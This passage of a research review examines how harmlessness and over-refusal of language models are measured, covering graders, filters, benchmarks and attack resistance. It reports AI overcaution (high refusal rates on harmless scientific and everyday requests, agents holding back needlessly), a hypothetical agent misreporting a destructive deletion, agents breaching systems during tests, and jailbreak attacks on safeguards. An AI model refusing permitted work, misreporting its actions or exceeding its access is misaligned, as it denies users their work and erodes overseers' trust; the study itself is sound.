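| GPT-6 Astra, difficult requests | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Handled more safely | Refused less often |

The results for Sonnet 5 come from Anthropic, and those for Opus 5.5 come from that model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). In each of the two rows on security tasks, the model improved on one kind of request and did worse on the other, much like the models in OpenAI's 2024 experiment. Astra improved on both. AI feedback evidently doesn't have to make a model refuse often, but it hasn't eliminated the trade-off.

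In OpenAI's tests of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That change is much larger than any in Anthropic's harmless rates, but the two companies' figures are not comparable because OpenAI's prompts were attacks designed to get past the model's refusals, while Anthropic's were more straightforward requests.

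### Who grades the responses, and on which requests

OpenAI's page of evaluations for models before Astra describes an automatic grader that checks whether a response is unsafe and whether it refuses needlessly. For Astra, the main measure is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's safety policies allow. The company warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so readers should not compare scores from different cards.

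When harmful responses are this rare, a few grading errors can account for most of the reported failures. If a model gives 2 harmful responses to 1,000 requests, and a grader catches both but also wrongly flags 3 good responses, the reported harmless rate is 99.5 percent instead of 99.8. Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 for general use. Thezvi noticed that some of its harmlessness scores had fallen, but suspected that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong.

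The opposite error is more dangerous. If the judge used in training and the grader used in testing both overlook the same kind of harm, the model won't be trained to avoid it and the test results won't include it. If a model responded harmfully to 52 of 1,000 requests and the grader overlooked 50 of those responses, the measured harmless rate would be 99.8 percent when the true rate was 94.8 percent. This is the same problem of shared errors as in the agreement studies, except that here there would be no human labels to reveal it unless someone checked a sample by hand.

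The choice of requests can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built its difficult benchmark around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. If two models each fail on 2 percent of all requests, and their failures are unrelated, they are equally safe overall. But on a test made up entirely of requests that the first model reliably fails, the first would score zero and the second 98 percent. OpenAI also said it expected older models to score lower on its fixed set of attacks because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

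Even so, some of Astra's improvement is probably real. Half of the prompts in that fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt over several turns, and OpenAI had kept those out of training too.

### Why the figures do not isolate AI feedback

Measuring the labeller's effect requires two models that differ only in the labeller, like those in Google's experiment, and no developer has published such a pair for a deployed system. When Opus 5.5 or Astra does better or worse than its predecessor, the pre-training data, the example responses, the written policies and the amount of training may all have changed as well.

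A developer can change how a model behaves without further training, and so without new labels from people or from a model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, than without a system prompt. Claude Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt, and planned to correct the training in later models.

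Filters further separate what a model learned in training from what users see. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards. If a request to Fable 5 triggers a filter, for example because it concerns cyberattacks, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable and Mythos can therefore handle the same request differently even though they learned from the same labels. The filters trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, and they sometimes catch harmless requests.

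Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks may matter more to someone with a legitimate question about biology or security than any change in how often the model itself refuses.

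An invented example shows how a filter could reverse the ranking of two models.

| | Harmful requests the model answers | Share of those answers the filter stops | Harmful requests answered for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |

Model B had the better safety training, but users of model A receive fewer harmful answers. Some of the companies' tests avoid this problem. OpenAI ran its difficult benchmark and its attacks on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, and Anthropic left out its additional production safeguards when it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent. Those results reflect each model's own behaviour more directly, but they still combine the effects of every method used to train it.

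Safety filters can also depend on AI-generated training data. Anthropic trained its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that language models produced from written rules. Comparing a filtered product with an unfiltered one therefore does not cleanly separate the effect of AI feedback from that of other safeguards.

Companies' decisions to use AI feedback are some evidence that it works, since the companies have seen internal results that outsiders have not. But a model's judgments are much quicker and cheaper to collect than human ones, so a developer that releases several models a year would have good reason to use them even if careful human judgments were slightly better.

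## What the harmlessness measurements leave out

Most comparisons of human and AI labels measured harmlessness by having a person or a model judge chat responses to provocative prompts. A policy can do well on such a test and still refuse reasonable requests, produce harmful responses when prompted by a skilled attacker, or cause damage with the tools it controls.

### Refusing harmless requests

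Google's comparison did not measure over-refusal, which researchers usually test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of these, written by hand, including questions about gutting a fish, killing time at an airport and building a weapon in the game Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made with small edits to safe ones, so that a model can't pass by answering everything. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person.

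In 2023, the largest Llama 2 model, running with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions it was tested on and partly refused another 21.6 percent. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent. The model had been trained on the same labels both times, so the difference can't be due to who or what supplied them.

Leading models now score high on XSTest. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists October 2025 scores of 0.95 to 0.99 for six of them, where 1 is perfect. The scores come from a set of five safety tests that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford introduced in *HELM Safety* (2024). Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* results page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

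*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such requests. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each as several harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 supposedly harmless requests. About 1,000 of them, each refused by at least three leading models, form a hard subset. The benchmark also includes 600 harmful requests.

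The three voting models accepted 16 percent of harmful requests as safe, compared with 8 percent for human experts. Cui and colleagues calculate that at most about 1.8 percent of the accepted requests are harmful, which could mean up to 1,400 requests, more than the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful requests, so the mislabelled ones may be concentrated in the hard subset, where a correct refusal counts as a mistake.

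Results on the hard subset suggest that neither human nor AI labels guarantee or prevent over-refusal. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained with human feedback, refused 96.0 percent of these requests. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, which introduced RLAIF, refused 91.0 percent. These figures exaggerate the problem because the subset consists of requests that similar models had refused. Later models from both companies refused much less often, with Llama 3.1 70B at 3.0 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 43.8 percent.

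OpenAI's comparison of human labels with rules is better evidence because both policies came from the same company. The policy trained on human labels refused more harmless requests, but this was probably because its training data contained too few examples of needless refusals.

### A better harmless rate can hide a worse policy

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models on both harmful and harmless requests. The results for two of the models show how a harmless rate can mislead. The study did not compare human with AI labels, but the same calculation would apply to two policies that differed only in their labeller.

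| OR-Bench result | Policy A: Falcon3 7B | Policy B: Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses to harmful requests | 0.00% | 0.16% |
| Harmless requests refused | 9.47% | 0.80% |
| Expected mistakes on 1,000 requests of each kind | 95 | 10 |

Policy A has the better harmless rate, but policy B makes about a tenth as many mistakes. B's 0.16 percent is about one harmful response in the whole test, so chance could easily explain A's lead.

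The choice between them still depends on how bad a harmful response is. If users send equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, A is preferable only if one harmful response is more than

(9.47 − 0.80) / 0.16 ≈ 54

times as bad as one needless refusal. If harmless requests are nine times as common, the threshold rises to about 490. A developer might reasonably accept hundreds of needless refusals to prevent one useful answer about a weapon of mass destruction, but probably not to prevent one rude joke.

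Across the 21 models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful responses (r = −0.032), and they describe the two as effectively independent. But one model, Airavata, has a large influence on this result. It refused 40.70 percent of harmless requests and responded harmfully to 11.70 percent of harmful ones. Among 18 of the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.4, so the models that refused more harmless requests tended to give fewer harmful responses.

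Cui and colleagues found a much stronger trade-off in 2024. Among their 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. The two studies used different models and different sets of harmless requests, so their results do not show whether the trade-off has weakened since then. In both studies, some models handled both harmful and harmless requests well, so a model can become safer without becoming much more cautious.

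A model may also refuse one wording of a request and accept another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most over-refusal tests score each request separately and so can't detect this inconsistency. A model could refuse only 5 percent of the requests in a test, yet frustrate a much larger share of users if small changes in wording often led to refusals.

### Refusals in specialist work

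Everyday questions don't show how a model treats people whose work involves dangerous subjects. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests for help with protein research, in 47 sets of three. The requests in a set describe the same kind of task, but one concerns an ordinary human protein, one a protein from a dangerous germ, and one a protein with a recognised potential for misuse. The refusal rates of 19 models on the same requests ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

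Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, compared the models using Youden's J:

J = share of high-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting high-risk requests. J counts refusing a high-risk request as correct, which scientists with a legitimate reason to send one might dispute.

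The refusals may not come from the model itself. Of those from Anthropic's models, 99.8 percent carried the same reason code, which suggests a standard safeguard rather than case-by-case judgment. Similarly, in *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, Claude Opus 5 refused 64 percent of items and the newer Opus 5.5 refused 41 percent, nearly always because the items triggered restrictions on cybersecurity content. Some of these refusals may have been justified.

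In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5 refused none of the 1,490 requests about laboratory procedures, while Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1 percent. A single over-refusal rate for Opus 5 would therefore depend almost entirely on which subject was tested. If a filter blocks the request, switching between human and AI labellers would not help the user.

### Resistance to skilled attackers

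Neither Anthropic's test nor Google's was much like an attack by a skilled person with plenty of time. If a model responds harmfully to 0.2 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Real attempts to get a harmful response from a model are not independent. The model may refuse the same request every time, or an attacker may learn from each failure, so a harmless rate of 99.8 percent could mean that the model resists repeated attempts well or hardly at all.

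The choice of prompts affects a model's score even without attack techniques. The table shows the October 2025 scores for six models on three of the HELM tests.

| Model | Anthropic red-team prompts | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
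| Grok 4 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

The red-team prompts come from conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had with older models. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page lists this test as saturated too. All six models scored at least 0.96 on it, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, which covers subjects such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm. Repeating the early comparisons with current models and the old prompts would probably produce a tie, even if the models differed on more dangerous requests.

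HELM's HarmBench scores don't measure resistance to attack either. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, HELM uses direct requests for harmful content, while the original test also used 16 attack methods. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) that the cost of reliably defeating the safeguards of four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI tested whole systems, including any filters and monitoring, so the result cannot show how much the training labels contributed.

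Stronger defences can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Cui and colleagues added a system prompt that told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe. Its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and about 55 points on harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points. A comparison of human and AI labels under attack would need to measure both kinds of refusal, preferably against attackers who can adapt to each policy.

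AI feedback may have a practical advantage here because developers can cheaply label responses to many new attacks. That would help only if the labeller recognised harmful requests that were disguised to get past the policy. Human experts might notice some disguises that a model misses, but they could review far fewer responses.

### Harm through actions

The early comparisons scored what a model wrote. Current models also act as agents that run programs, edit files and send messages, so the written response can be the least important part of what they do. An agent might politely report that it has tidied a folder when it has deleted records that someone needed, and a labeller who sees only the report would probably approve of it.

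*SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents, when about to act, choose correctly between proceeding and holding back. Proceeding is correct in 52.8 percent of cases. Each model decides each case five times. Going by each model's most frequent decision, the models held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0 percent of those where they should have held back.

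In this test, excessive caution was a much more common mistake than wrongly proceeding. But the 1 percent could still matter, since an agent that faced a hundred such decisions a day would wrongly proceed about once a day. The benchmark also isn't a set of harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would help someone deliberately trying to commit a crime.

Needless refusals can also do more harm in this setting. A person in a chat can rephrase a refused question, but Weidener and colleagues note that a refusal partway through an automated research task ends the whole task. If an agent had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing each harmless step, it would complete about 60 percent of ten-step tasks.

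A harmless rate for chat responses is a poor guide to what agents might do without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

A labeller would have to examine an agent's actions and their effects to discourage this kind of behaviour. A model can read long records of an agent's work more cheaply than a person can, which favours AI feedback. But the records may not show that a system belongs to somebody else or that a deleted file was the only copy, while a person who knows the system might be aware of this. AI feedback could therefore do better or worse relative to human feedback when labellers judge actions than it did in the chat experiments.

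### Who decides what is harmful?

A single harmless rate doesn't show whether some groups find more of a model's responses harmful than others do. Suppose nine-tenths of users consider 98 percent of policy A's responses harmless, but the remaining tenth, a minority group that the model often demeans, consider only 60 percent harmless. The overall rate is 94.2 percent. Policy B, whose responses both groups consider harmless 93 percent of the time, would score lower even though it treats the minority far better.

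Majority votes can hide harms that only a minority of people recognise. If a tenth of people would recognise a response as harmful, and three randomly chosen raters vote on it, the majority will call it harmful less than 3 percent of the time. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues at Google released in 2023, keeps each rater's judgments of the safety of conversations, along with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and other details, so researchers can examine which groups disagree.

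Al Hasan and Biswas found large differences in how models treated prompts about different groups. Airavata gave harmful responses to 4.22 percent of hateful prompts overall, but to 8.99 percent of those about mental disability. Llama 3.1 8B seldom gave harmful responses but refused 16.32 percent of harmless prompts about Jewish people. An older Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. A filter or policy that avoids insulting a group by refusing to discuss it may still score well on harmlessness.

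Human labels do not necessarily reflect what people value, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied annotators who rated similar prompts more than once. In one dataset, the typical annotator gave clearly different scores within more than a third of the similar pairs they rated. In another, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

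The less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful, so these inconsistencies did not average out. Excluding those annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The consistent annotators were not necessarily right, because someone can consistently apply a definition of harm that most people would reject. Ghafouri and colleagues also did not test whether excluding inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models.

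Developers also need to decide what they want from annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the developers' own views to cases the developers have no time to judge.
- **Evidence:** annotators provide information about a fact, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or about what a community finds offensive.
- **Authority:** annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the people it will affect.

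Whether agreement between annotators is a good sign depends on their role. If they are judging whether a dose is dangerous, disagreement means that some of them are wrong. But when annotators represent a divided public, their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn, and a labeller that always matches the majority would lose that information. Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgments about accuracy, offensiveness and political questions in different ways.

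Anyone can read and dispute a constitution, as Beltoft and colleagues point out, and this counts in favour of AI feedback. A group that objects to a principle can propose a different one, and Huang and colleagues' experiment with a public constitution shows that developers can use such proposals in training.

But reading a principle doesn't reveal how the labeller will apply it. According to Coyne, a model that decides whether a response is harmful relies on meanings and intuitions from its pre-training data, which may reflect community standards, independent moral reasoning or both. Everyone could accept a principle against demeaning people, yet the labeller might still overlook insults to disabled people. Disabled people would need to see the labels or test the labeller to discover this. Written principles let people dispute part of the process, which most collections of human labels don't,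 but the way the labeller applies those principles can be just as hidden as human labelling.

### When a model grades the test

People judged the final policies in Anthropic's and Google's comparisons. Many later studies use a model as the judge instead. That model may make the same errors as the AI labeller or give higher ratings to responses that resemble its own, and either could make AI feedback look better than it is.

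Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, grade the same responses. The two graders' over-refusal rates for the tested models were strongly correlated (r = 0.990), but their harmful-response rates were much less so (r = 0.356). The graders disagreed most about responses that gave indirect help or began with a warning. Over-refusal is evidently easier to measure than harmlessness, at least with these graders.

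The Llama grader rated 0.11 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses as harmful, while the Qwen grader rated 1.12 percent as harmful. That difference of about one percentage point is as large as the improvement in harmless rate from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5. The Llama grader may have been lenient towards a model from its own family, or the Qwen grader may have been stricter with every model.

One of the researchers reviewed 50 XSTest responses on which the graders had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and the Qwen grader on 41. The two counts add up to more than 50, presumably because the researcher treated a refusal and a safe answer as the same verdict. The review provides no evidence that the Llama grader was generally worse. However, the Llama grader found no harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B on XSTest, so the review provides little evidence about whether the grader was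 lenient towards that model.

Choosing graders from companies whose models aren't being tested reduces the risk of favouritism. Weidener and colleagues used three graders, none of them made by a developer whose models they were testing. For a comparison of human and AI labels, the grader should also come from a different developer than the AI labeller. People would still need to check a sample of responses, including some that every grader approved, for mistakes that all the models share.

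A model's judgments of requests can also differ from its own behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that voted on which OR-Bench requests were safe, yet it refused 88.0 percent of those in the hard subset. The other two models may have outvoted it on some of these requests, but it probably voted that others were safe and still refused them. A model's own responses are therefore a poor guide to how it will grade those of other models.

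Some graders fail to give a verdict. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, explicitly told several models to act as judges of prompts in those languages, but up to 70 percent of their judgments of unsafe prompts failed or were blocked.

Excluding responses that have no verdict could make the score very misleading. Suppose a grader judges only 30 of 100 responses and calls 27 of them harmless. The reported harmless rate is 90 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 27 to 97 percent, even if all 30 verdicts are correct. The same failures would prevent an AI labeller from labelling many of the most important training pairs, and people who speak the language would have a clear advantage in labelling them.

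*AfriGuard* also does not count a response as evidence of safe behaviour just because it is too incoherent or irrelevant to cause harm. Google's harmless rate did not make this distinction, so a model that writes badly in a particular language could appear safer in that language than in English.

### Harm that develops over time

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might gradually stop confiding in friends, even if every response is kind and accurate. A labeller comparing two of those responses has little reason to reject either and may prefer the warmer one. Training on many such labels could make the chatbot more comforting and the user more dependent on it.

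Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what comforts patients at the time instead of what helps them later. Human labels carry this risk because immediate approval is easy to collect. A model that predicts which response people will prefer could have the same problem, while one that follows a principle against encouraging dependence might avoid it. The labeller would need to see enough conversation history to notice a pattern, and even a complete history may not show what has changed in the user's life.

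Other harms are visible only across many users. A political bias in one answer may be too small for a rater to notice, but it could affect public debate if millions of people receive similar answers. A single AI labeller could apply such a bias throughout the training data. A clear principle about impartiality would reduce that risk only if the labeller recognised the bias.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft did not measure user dependence or political bias in their comparisons of human and AI labels. To measure dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different models and follow their wellbeing and habits for months. To measure political bias, they would have to compare a model's answers to many related questions and track readers' opinions.
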